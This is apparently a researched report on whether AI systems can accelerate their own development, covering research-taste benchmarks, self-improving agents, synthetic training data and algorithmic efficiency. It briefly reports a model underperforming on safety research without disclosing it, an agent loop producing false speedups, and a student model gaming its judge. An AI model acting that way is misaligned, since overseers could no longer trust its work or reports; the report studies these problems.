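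The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that top the ECI. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts.

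A model can score 82% and still fall short on every task because the parts of a research project depend on each other. A plan that asks a good question, finds the right data and then makes the wrong comparison might earn most of the marks, but nobody could use it without redoing the analysis. If a project needs ten things done properly and a model has an independent 82% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right about 14% of the time. At 95%, that rises to 60%. Models could therefore go from nearly useless to useful on such projects over a fairly small range of scores, which makes it hard to predict what will happen as scores rise.

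Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the ECI but 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks. This matters for the elasticity *b* because Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by the ECI, and two models with the same ECI may contribute quite different amounts to research. The relation between the index and the pace of discovery could still hold on average, but a company would be unwise to infer from a one-point gain in the ECI that its new model will be more useful to its researchers.

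Epoch mainly studies AI, and its work may differ from training AI systems in ways that favour people or models. But OpenAI, which is an AI company, also found a gap between checkable tasks and real work. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection, Newsroom America reports, though people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

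### Judging the result

Research depends on interpreting results correctly, and the limited evidence mostly suggests that models do this poorly. Hong found that models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. In METR's update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is relevant to AI research because readers in both fields have to judge whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given, and they can't settle that by running a program.

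A model's preference for its own work would be especially harmful in an automated research loop. An agent might propose a change to a training recipe, test it and write up the result, and another copy of the same model might then review the write-up. If both copies find the same kind of weak argument convincing, the review adds little protection, and errors would accumulate even as the number of experiments grew.

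The same preference casts some doubt on Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude judged suggestions from other Claude models. The judge did not always favour those models, since it preferred the researcher in about four out of five of the 127 strong moments. But a milder bias could still have raised both figures. Experienced researchers could measure the bias by judging a sample of the same moments without knowing who had suggested what.

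A low score does not always mean that a model lacks ability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and did not disclose this.

### Improving the agent around the model

A research agent consists of a model and the software around it, which gives the model instructions and tools and sets the rules for deciding what to try next. A company can make the agent a better researcher, in the sense used here, without retraining the model. For example, an agent that writes forecasting programs might always revise its latest attempt, even after a change made the forecasts worse. If someone edits its code so that it revises its best attempt instead, it may find a better program in the same number of trials.

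In AIDE², which the startup Weco released in July 2026, one agent spent eight days making such edits to another agent's code. The result beat a version that human engineers had refined for two years. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (roughly, "How does AI teach itself?"), by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), describes the cycle that systems of this kind share. They propose a change, run it, check the result, store the versions that work and start the next round from them.

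The comparison looks fairly careful. According to Noqta, the human-made version was the agent Weco used in production, so the baseline was not a weak one. Weco gave every evaluation a fixed dollar budget, so no agent could win by spending more on computing. It also tested the new agents on benchmarks and kinds of task not used during the eight days, including weather forecasting. An agent that had only memorised tricks for its practice tasks would have had trouble with these.

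Agents with the same dollar budget can run different numbers of experiments. If each agent has $20 for a task and the old one spends $2 per attempt, it gets ten attempts, while a new one that reaches the same decisions with half as much text gets twenty. The new agent could win because it is cheaper, without being better at choosing what to try. This hardly matters to a company that pays the bill, but to find out whether the agent has better research taste, Weco would have to compare results after the same number of attempts.

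Any system that searches for higher scores will also find ways to get them without doing the work. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes that AIDE² produced some false speedups. Hidden tests and private scores work better against this than instructions not to cheat. Weco split its scores into public and private ones. Noqta reports that in at least one case the loop found a bug in its own evaluation software and fixed it instead of exploiting it.

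An agent that gets better at machine learning tasks does not necessarily get better at improving agents, and only that would make the process recursive. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Weco claims only "Level 1" for AIDE² on its own scale of self-improvement, and Levels 2 and 3 remain unproven.

Weco could test this directly by having the original and improved agents each spend eight days and the same fixed budget rewriting the same starting agent. If the original raised the starting agent's score from 50 to 60 and the improved one raised it from 50 to 65, the improved one would be better at improving agents. This would still not establish a recursive gain in the sense of *From Grind to Grasp*, because the next real round would begin at 60 rather than 50, and improvements may be harder to find there.

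Skill at the tasks on which AIDE² selects its agents may carry over to rewriting agents, since both involve programming with a score attached. But the feedback on a rewritten agent is slower and noisier. Finding out whether a change helps requires running the agent on many tasks, and a lucky run can make a useless change look good. An agent that does well when it gets a clear score after each attempt may therefore do badly at rewriting agents.

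The wider literature leaves the question open. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that generate their own training data, revise their own programs or automate experiments. In limited settings, some of these systems have improved how they produce later updates. Wen concludes that they do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement, and lists the quality of feedback and the lack of independent validation among the main constraints. Both constraints concern judging results, the part of research where models seem weakest.

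### Can the loop do without judgement?

Models may not need good judgement to speed up their own development. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. In the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, *b* and *c* then refer only to narrow capability, so a company could meet the condition with models that were poor at running a business or advising a patient.

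Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while broad capability did not. Let *k* be the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If *k* stays constant, broad capability accelerates along with efficiency. If it falls as efficiency rises, the condition for broad capability becomes

*a* + *b* × *c* + *s* > 1

where *s* is the percentage change in *k* for each 1% rise in efficiency, and is negative here.

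In the earlier stronger-feedback case, *a* + *bc* was about 1.05. If *k* falls by 10% each time efficiency doubles, *s* is about −0.15 and the sum is about 0.89. With every doubling, the growth rate of efficiency then rises by about 3%, while the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7%. Anyone who tracked only the model's usefulness in the wider economy would see progress slow while research inside the company sped up.

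Cunningham and colleagues think ordinary scaling might be enough to make models superhuman at optimising algorithms, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Progress in practical skills, meanwhile, might be limited by a lack of data. They also say that separating the two so cleanly is a strong simplification. Faster progress in optimising algorithms might extend to much of mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check, and eventually to other work.

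In the model, narrow capability means whatever helps to find better algorithms, which is not the same as skill at checkable tasks. If finding better algorithms takes research taste, then taste is part of narrow capability, and an AI system without taste will have little narrow capability. To conclude that the loop can do without judgement, one must also assume that a company can keep finding better algorithms by trying changes and keeping the ones that score higher.

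This is more plausible for some parts of AI research than for others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little time or compute, as in making inference more efficient, and less with a model's architecture, the basic design of its network. A program can time a piece of inference code in seconds. Properly checking a new architecture can require an expensive training run, so somebody has to choose which few candidates to test. Agents already search automatically for better training recipes on small models, where checking also takes little compute. If architecture and similar choices account for much of the remaining progress, models will need judgement to sustain the feedback loop.

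In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts the premise. He accepts that agents will be useful for lowering a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. But people do not always find a model with a lower loss more useful, and a model that improves at some things does not necessarily get better at designing experiments or building its successor. In terms of the equation, he expects *b* to be lower than benchmark scores suggest.

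Lambert's main reason is that building a leading model means improving many things at once. Post-training is the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Lambert puts more than 90% of its difficulty in the last one to three per cent of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at something else. An agent that optimises one number can easily make the model worse elsewhere. For example, it might raise a mathematics score by two points with a change that makes the model worse at following instructions. If the score didn't measure instruction-following, the change would look like progress. He says the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together.

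He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so ten thousand of them will repeat much of each other's work. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and perhaps thirty, but few people could think of three hundred worthwhile tasks a day, and he thinks the models will soon have the same problem. Hong's finding that models reuse existing ideas is consistent with this. If agents were original enough to explore different directions, adding more of them would bring larger gains.

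Lambert supports his view with the history of AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design with statistical search. People were very excited about it during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. The comparison is limited because AutoML programs searched through options people had listed in advance, while a language model can read the literature, write new code and explain what went wrong. Lambert agrees that language models will do more than AutoML did. He thinks they will move from writing kernels to choosing architectures, and will automate basic research on models.

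The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Lambert's Interconnects essay accepts that models will improve their successors, but denies that these improvements will compound without losses. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar outcome, in which growth spurts end once the easy parts of the problem are exhausted. They differ more on what happens if models do acquire judgement. Lambert expects research ability to level off because there are too many possible directions and no single target to aim at. He points out that models' writing similarly stopped improving at a certain level of human taste, where readers' preferences conflict.

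Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Models once failed to explain jokes, solve linguistic riddles or work out what people were thinking, and later succeeded. These examples are only weak evidence about research taste, because people can recognise a good answer to a joke or riddle at once, which lets developers tell whether a model has improved, while the value of a research direction may not be clear for years. A model could learn to sound like an experienced researcher before anyone knew whether its advice was good.

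The recent results support Anthropic's view of the direction of change and Lambert's view of how far models still have to go. Next-step decisions improved between November 2025 and April 2026, and METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose over the past year, so judgement has not stopped improving. But most of these measurements assess only a proposal or a report, and none tests whether a model's choices lead to a better model. To settle the question, a company could give successive models the same compute and the same training project, then compare the models they build on many measures, including some they had never seen while building. Lambert says the closest existing measure is PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents handle post-training, but he expects its scores to become distorted very quickly as developers aim at them.

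## Can models make the training data that improves their successors?

A company can try to make its next model better at AI research by giving it better training data. Models already produce much of this data. They filter and rewrite web text, write solutions for other models to imitate, grade answers, and build practice tasks with automatic checks. The source of any improvement is less obvious, since a model that only repeats what it has learned should add little to its successor's abilities.

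### Filtering and rewriting text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Much of the web is badly written or useless, so developers use small models to score pages and keep the best. They may also have a language model rewrite the weaker pages, for example as textbook passages, and mix the results with ordinary text.

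*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a test of rewriting with a fixed training budget. Replacing half of the high-quality web text with rewritten low-quality text raised the benchmark score from 11.82 to 12.99. Models trained only on synthetic text did worse than models trained on a mixture, whatever instructions the rewriting model was given. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the best mixture for one common kind of rewriting was about 30% rewritten and 70% ordinary web text.

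A rewritten page adds little to the original, but it can be easier to learn from. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six open models, includes an extreme case. The team added questions to web pages, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs, and had a program compute the answers. Any careful reader could work out these answers from the page, but the team reasons that they spell out a computation the page leaves implicit.

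### Solutions from another model

In distillation, one model writes solutions, usually with its reasoning, and another learns to imitate them. The K2 Team took about 250 million mathematics problems and had two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, solve them. It discarded unfinished answers and put the rest, about 1.2 trillion tokens, into its pre-training data. One of its smaller models has 3.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Before its final stage of training, that model scored 88.2% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. Qwen3.5-4B, a competing model of similar size, scored 81.2% after its final stage. The two models differ in many other ways, so distillation may explain only part of the gap.

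A student model that only imitates its teacher will be at best about as good as the teacher. The K2 Team avoids this limit by giving the teacher an easier problem than the student gets. For questions about long documents, the teacher sees only a few short passages, writes a question about them and answers it. The team then replaces the passages with the whole document, which can be 512,000 tokens long. The student learns to find answers that the teacher might have missed in the whole document.

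For programming tasks, the team adds an adviser, a second model that can see the reference solution and the hidden tests. When the teacher is about to submit a flawed program, the adviser hints at where to look for the flaw. The extra knowledge here comes from whoever wrote the solution and the tests.

### A model's judgement as the reward

Many tasks have no reference solution, but a developer can still train a model on them by having another model judge its answers and reinforcing those the judge prefers. Tong, Li and colleagues tried this with research ideas in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026). They first trained judges on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 69.7% to 82.7%. They then had another model propose groups of follow-up ideas to published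 papers. A smaller judge compared every idea with the others in its group, and ideas that won more comparisons earned a higher reward.

A panel of three other language models preferred the trained proposer's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But the win rate was 73% when the judge had no training on citations, so the citation data added only 8.5 percentage points. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so it is unclear whether the proposer developed better taste or learned to write abstracts that language models like.

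The risk is greater when a model grades itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a study in which rewards based on a model's confidence reinforced its most confident mistakes.

### Practice tasks with automatic checks

Models can also write checkable tasks for training other models. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had language models clone real websites. Because the researchers control the clone, a program can inspect its internal state and check whether an agent completed its task. Agents trained on the clones could also handle websites they had not trained on.

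*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that automatically built 1,535 practice environments. After drafting a task, the system has an agent attempt it, which reveals any parts that the draft made too simple or had already completed. The system then rebuilds the task and later extends it with steps that depend on earlier results. A model trained to imitate 2,852 recorded attempts improved on 12 benchmarks covering programming, office work and general reasoning. Developers can also use environments like these for reinforcement learning.

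Writing a task that is hard for the right reasons is difficult. According to *AutoGym* (2026), tasks that models write in a single pass often have convoluted wording, but another model of similar ability can solve them.

Absolute Zero, a system surveyed by Chen and colleagues, starts without human-written tasks. A single model learns both to pose problems near the limit of its ability and to solve them. The difficulty has to be about right because reinforcement learning works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem that it solves 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of getting at least one right and one wrong. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, the chance is only 8%, so the model learns nothing from most of the computation.

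### Where new information comes from

Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. In 20 independent attempts, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of producing at least one correct solution. If a checker can find that solution, the developer can train the next model on it. Without a checker, the developer can't tell the correct solutions, on average two of the 20, from the wrong ones, and training on all of them would mostly reinforce the mistakes.

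The checker therefore supplies information that the model lacked. Learning that an answer is right, when it had a one in ten chance of being right, provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The search also takes 20 times as much compute as a single answer, but training on the result lets the successor solve the problem in fewer attempts. If the successor solves it half the time, the developer can use the remaining attempts on harder problems. The number of attempts needed rises quickly with difficulty. At a success rate of 1%, an 88% chance of finding a solution takes about 210 attempts, and if the model can never solve a problem, more attempts don't help.

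Checkers also make mistakes, which matter more on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model has a 10% success rate, 20 attempts yield on average 2 right answers and 0.9 accepted wrong ones, so about 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. At a 1% success rate, the averages are 0.2 and 0.99, so about 83% are wrong. A checker that was good enough for one generation of problems can therefore let many errors into the training data when the next generation is harder.

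Chen and colleagues rank checkers by how trustworthy they are: proof checkers first, then tests that run a program, then models that act as judges, and last a model's own confidence. Researchers have generally demonstrated stronger self-improvement with more trustworthy checkers. In one experiment from Chen and colleagues' survey, models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. With a single verification step in the third round, the models made progress again.

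A proof checker applies known rules, whereas a laboratory experiment or a training run can reveal new facts. AI research gets such facts mostly by training models and measuring them, which is expensive.

Some models improve without an explicit checker. Chen and colleagues mention one that got better at programming by training on its own unverified samples. The sampling method discarded unlikely continuations, which may have acted as mild selection. How far such gains can go is an open question.

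### Model collapse and the replies

When successive models train on unfiltered model output, each can lose some of the variety of the one before. Suppose 1% of a collection of documents concerns a rare subject. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 documents, on which its successor trains. The chance that none of them concerns the rare subject is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model learns of the subject. A subject with a 5% share would disappear only 0.6% of the time. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer things.

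This loss is called model collapse. Chen and colleagues' main evidence for it is a *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, in which models trained on their own output lost the rare cases first and then degenerated.

The simplest remedy is to keep the real data in every generation's training set, so that a subject lost in one generation can return in the next. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), models did best when trained on a mixture of real and synthetic documents. With a budget of about a trillion tokens, the best amount of synthetic text was 125 billion tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model and 250 billion for a model twice as large. The experiments didn't go above 250 billion, so the best amount for the larger model may be higher.

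Another common reply is to verify the synthetic data, but the K2 Team mostly did not. Its pre-training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and the team did not check most of the mathematics or run the generated code. The team argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would lose more than it gained. This is plausible for pre-training, where the model learns from each token separately. But in reinforcement learning, the reward often applies to the whole answer, and a model will learn to exploit any error that earns a reward.

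The team worried more about repetition, so it varied its instructions along many independent dimensions, which gave about 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. It measured variety by how well the text compressed, since repetitive text compresses better. The models performed well, but *K2-Horizon* is weak evidence about collapse because other models had written much of the synthetic text and the team did not repeat the process over many generations.

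Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be fully closed. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough to prevent degradation. An automatic checker does not guarantee stability. In one programming study they cite, a model's success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though correct automatic tests supplied the reward.

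### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly come from data. He points out that Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that match the skills people test. He admits that he is arguing from experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

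*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that trained models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. The measured gain from using both was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the two gains overlap and the total can't be cleanly divided between data and recipe.

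The result supports Millidge for small models, but it may not hold for the largest. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection helps them more. Many improvements in model design also matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

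Even if Millidge is right, not all progress in data is feedback from AI. The experiment did not test synthetic data, and most of its gains came from better selection from a finite web. Millidge stresses the billions of dollars that companies spend on human experts who write questions and demonstrate solutions. He saw the need for so much human effort as a reason to expect general AI somewhat later. This spending becomes part of the feedback loop only as models take over the experts' work.

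Models could also take over the search for better data. The article on Patel's site credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could have found many past improvements by training on different datasets and comparing the results. That task would be checkable, but small tests can mislead. The K2 Team compared three data mixtures, and the one that did best with 1.5-billion-parameter models was predicted to do worst at 32 billion. An agent relying on the small test would have chosen that mixture, although the predicted gap between the best and worst at 32 billion was only about two points.

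Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data among the things that could weaken the feedback loop. They also cite the opposing view that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less.

### Can data teach research taste?

Better data could help a company pass the fixed-experiments test if it taught a model to choose experiments or interpret results. A useful training example would describe what a researcher knew when making a choice, the options available and how each one turned out. Published papers are a poor source because they leave out most failures and contain little about the options nobody tried. Citations reflect what other researchers found useful or interesting, which may not be what worked. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) finds that one researcher's taste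 can differ substantially from that of the wider population. A model that learns from the average opinion may therefore learn conventional taste.

Experimental results are a better guide. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system built on a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas in which the better idea was known. On unpublished projects, the system picked the better idea 63.6% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) obtains similar training pairs from public leaderboards, which provide measured results but cover only ideas that someone thought worth publishing.

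*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) comes close to running the fixed-experiments test. A language model was given a stream of possible changes to a small model's training and picked 24 to try. When it could read records of 244 earlier experiments in the same setting, its best pick improved the small model by 15.8% more than without them. Records from four other settings raised the gain by 11.6%. The number of new experiments stayed the same, so the benefit came from better choices. However, the model read the records in its prompt and did not train on them, and the averages cover only five trials.

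Those 244 experiments took resources to run. They show how running many experiments can later lead to better judgement, provided a company keeps its results, including the failures.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model to propose better experiments. They estimated that testing every proposal during training would have cost more than $16 million, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict the results from records of real experiments and used its predictions as the reward. They also ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the real results to the records. In total, they needed only 200 real training runs.

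They then tested the proposals on tasks that the model had not trained on, running four for each situation. Before training, the average proposal made the target model worse by 7.94 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. After training, the average proposal improved it by 17.06 thousandths. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol, the model that had supplied the rewards, improved it by an average of 6.51 thousandths. The student could outperform its judge partly because the results of real experiments kept correcting the judge. When Lin and colleagues left the records unchanged, the student learned to make proposals that the judge overrated, and the judge's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than chance.

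This is the clearest evidence so far that training data can improve research taste. Each proposer got the same number of runs, and the trained proposer's runs yielded more useful findings. The skill also carried over to a family of models excluded from its training. But every proposal was a single change to a small model that could be scored soon afterwards. Lin and colleagues did not test longer research projects, or whether the trained proposer could help build a better version of itself.

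Data for larger decisions will be much harder to collect. If a laboratory makes ten major research decisions a year and learns how each one turned out, it will need 20 years to match the 200 results that Lin and colleagues used. It will also rarely find out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Judgement learned from small experiments may carry over to such decisions, but no one has yet shown that it does.

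## How do gains in algorithmic efficiency return to research?

A gain in algorithmic efficiency saves computing power, and its effect on research depends on how the company uses what it saves. If training needs a tenth as much computing power, the company can train a more capable model with the same amount as before, run ten times as many experiments of the same size, or train an equally good model that needs less computing power to run. Only the more capable model can raise the quality of researchers, including how well they choose experiments. The other two uses allow more experiments or more copies of the model working as researchers.

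### Three ways to spend a tenfold saving

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power a year. It uses 10 for the final training run of its next model and 90 for 900 experiments. This is close to the split that Josh You of Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). Someone then finds a method that cuts the computing power needed for every training run by a factor of ten. The table shows what the company gets if it uses all the freed computing power for one purpose. The capability gain assumes, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI.

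| Use of the saving | Final run | Experiments | Running models | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | 90 | 0 | 900 experiments |
| A more capable model | 91 | 9 | 0 | 900 experiments and a model about 29 ECI points better |
| More experiments | 1 | 99 | 0 | 9,900 experiments and no gain in capability |
| More AI labour | 1 | 9 | 90 | 900 experiments, no gain in capability and 90 units for running AI workers |

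In practice the company does not face so sharp a choice, because a method, unlike a chip, can be used in every training run at once. If the company keeps the old split of 10 and 90, its next model gains about 15 points and it can still run 9,000 experiments. That is a large gain, close to the 16 points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the company instead moved the final run's saving into experiments, it would give up that gain for only 900 more experiments. A company that wants good researchers will therefore probably take the better model, which leaves it to decide how to use the saving on experiments.

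The better model is a better researcher only to the extent that its research taste improves along with its general capability. If taste doubles once for every two doublings of efficiency, for example, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the AI's taste by about 3.2. Taste also improves only once the new model is ready, whereas experiments need less compute as soon as the method works.

Ten times as many experiments won't usually bring ten times the progress, because somebody has to think of them and interpret them. The company could instead run the same number of experiments, each ten times larger. Small experiments can mislead, as the K2 Team's comparison of data mixtures might have done, so larger ones would give the company more reliable evidence, though they wouldn't improve its researchers' judgement.

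More efficient training methods can reduce the computation needed to run a model. Developers now tend to increase a model's parameters and its training data in equal proportion as they use more computation. If a new method reaches the old capability with a tenth of the training computation and keeps this balance, the model needs about 3.2 (the square root of ten) times fewer parameters. The computation needed to generate each word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the same amount of inference computation produces about three times as much AI labour, with the same research taste as before.

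### How fast does efficiency improve?

Published estimates of the pace have risen from about threefold to about tenfold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimated a factor of about six. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The tenfold saving in the example would take about 25 months at threefold a year, 15 at sixfold and 12 at tenfold.

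At least part of this apparent acceleration comes from differences in what the estimates measure. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training. The 2025 estimate captures some gains from post-training, and Ho's guess is meant to cover all of them. Post-training has improved a great deal since developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. But companies publish little about how much computation post-training takes, so the figure of ten relies heavily on judgement.

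The methods also have different weaknesses. One method compares models that reached the same score at different dates to see how far the training computation fell. Few such pairs exist, and some give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

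The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho's version assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. But the developers with the most chips may also have the best algorithms, in which case the model's estimate of one effect can include some of the other. Ho accepts that correcting this could reduce the growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original estimate. All these estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress.

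AI companies know their own training budgets and can avoid some of these problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) passes on a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that this total includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish also said that better training methods let models do more with the same computation or less, according to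 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation Claude models use. If they overestimated recent models by more than older ones, their estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. For example, if a model thought to need 3 × 10^26 operations needed only 10^26, its developer was three times as efficient as outsiders thought. Kaplan's statement therefore fits the higher estimates of progress better than the lower ones, although he gives no annual rate there to compare with Ho's.

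Rapid algorithmic progress does not show that AI produced it, since more computing power and staff could also explain it. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic has had more of it every year, as well as more staff. Cases where agents worked alone help show how much AI itself contributes.

### What agents find by themselves

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training code of a small language model. In his project, called autoresearch, the agent changes the code, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip and checks whether it predicts text better. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked together. These cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%.

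Only about one change in 35 worked, and the average successful one saved about 0.6%. The method is still worthwhile because each trial takes so little of a researcher's time. If a person spent twenty minutes on each attempt, 700 attempts would take nearly six weeks of full-time work. Karpathy said that he had not found these improvements by hand, but that they were not groundbreaking research. Most were small adjustments, such as new settings for the optimiser (the rule that updates the model during training). The agent also changed the random seed, which may improve one run by luck but doesn't help the next model.

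An 11% gain on a personal project may also be easier to find than the same gain on code that many experts have already improved. The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test. It is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and human researchers produce the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the researchers do.

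To estimate how much human work a speedup took, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model judge the effort behind each submission. The estimate was about 16 hours for a 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then started from a record training time of about 86 seconds, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for running the model and for chips to run experiments. METR retested their solutions many times because training times vary by chance.

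GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived the retests. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% speedup by human researchers costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The order of the models hardly changes, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the dollar values. The test may also have been unusually hard for agents, because earlier AI systems had already contributed to the starting code. Both leading models have since been replaced by much stronger ones.

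The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas in the solutions, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. Some of its gains were brittle, such as one from freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. The maintainer particularly liked one of its ideas, a faster way to load the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where each training step lost time.

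People have found much larger gains in the same competition. In October 2024, a new optimiser called Muon cut the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train models with a trillion parameters. Such ideas take a long time to find, and the contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on attempts that failed. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For such researchers, running experiments with a tenth of the compute would bring far less than tenfold progress.

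### Why the easy gains run out

Agents that make quick progress and then stall are what Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly, while an agent picks fast but reaches only the low ones. The share of apples left is

λ*e*^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high ones, which only people can.

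Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and, for the same money, picks them ten times as fast as people do (*r*_A = 1 and *r*_H = 0.1).

| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is about 5. At that budget, the agent makes as much progress as the people, but two agents would not make twice as much, because the second would find almost no improvements left to make. The best plan is to spend about 1.8 units on the agent, the point at which another dollar buys the same progress from either, and the rest on people.

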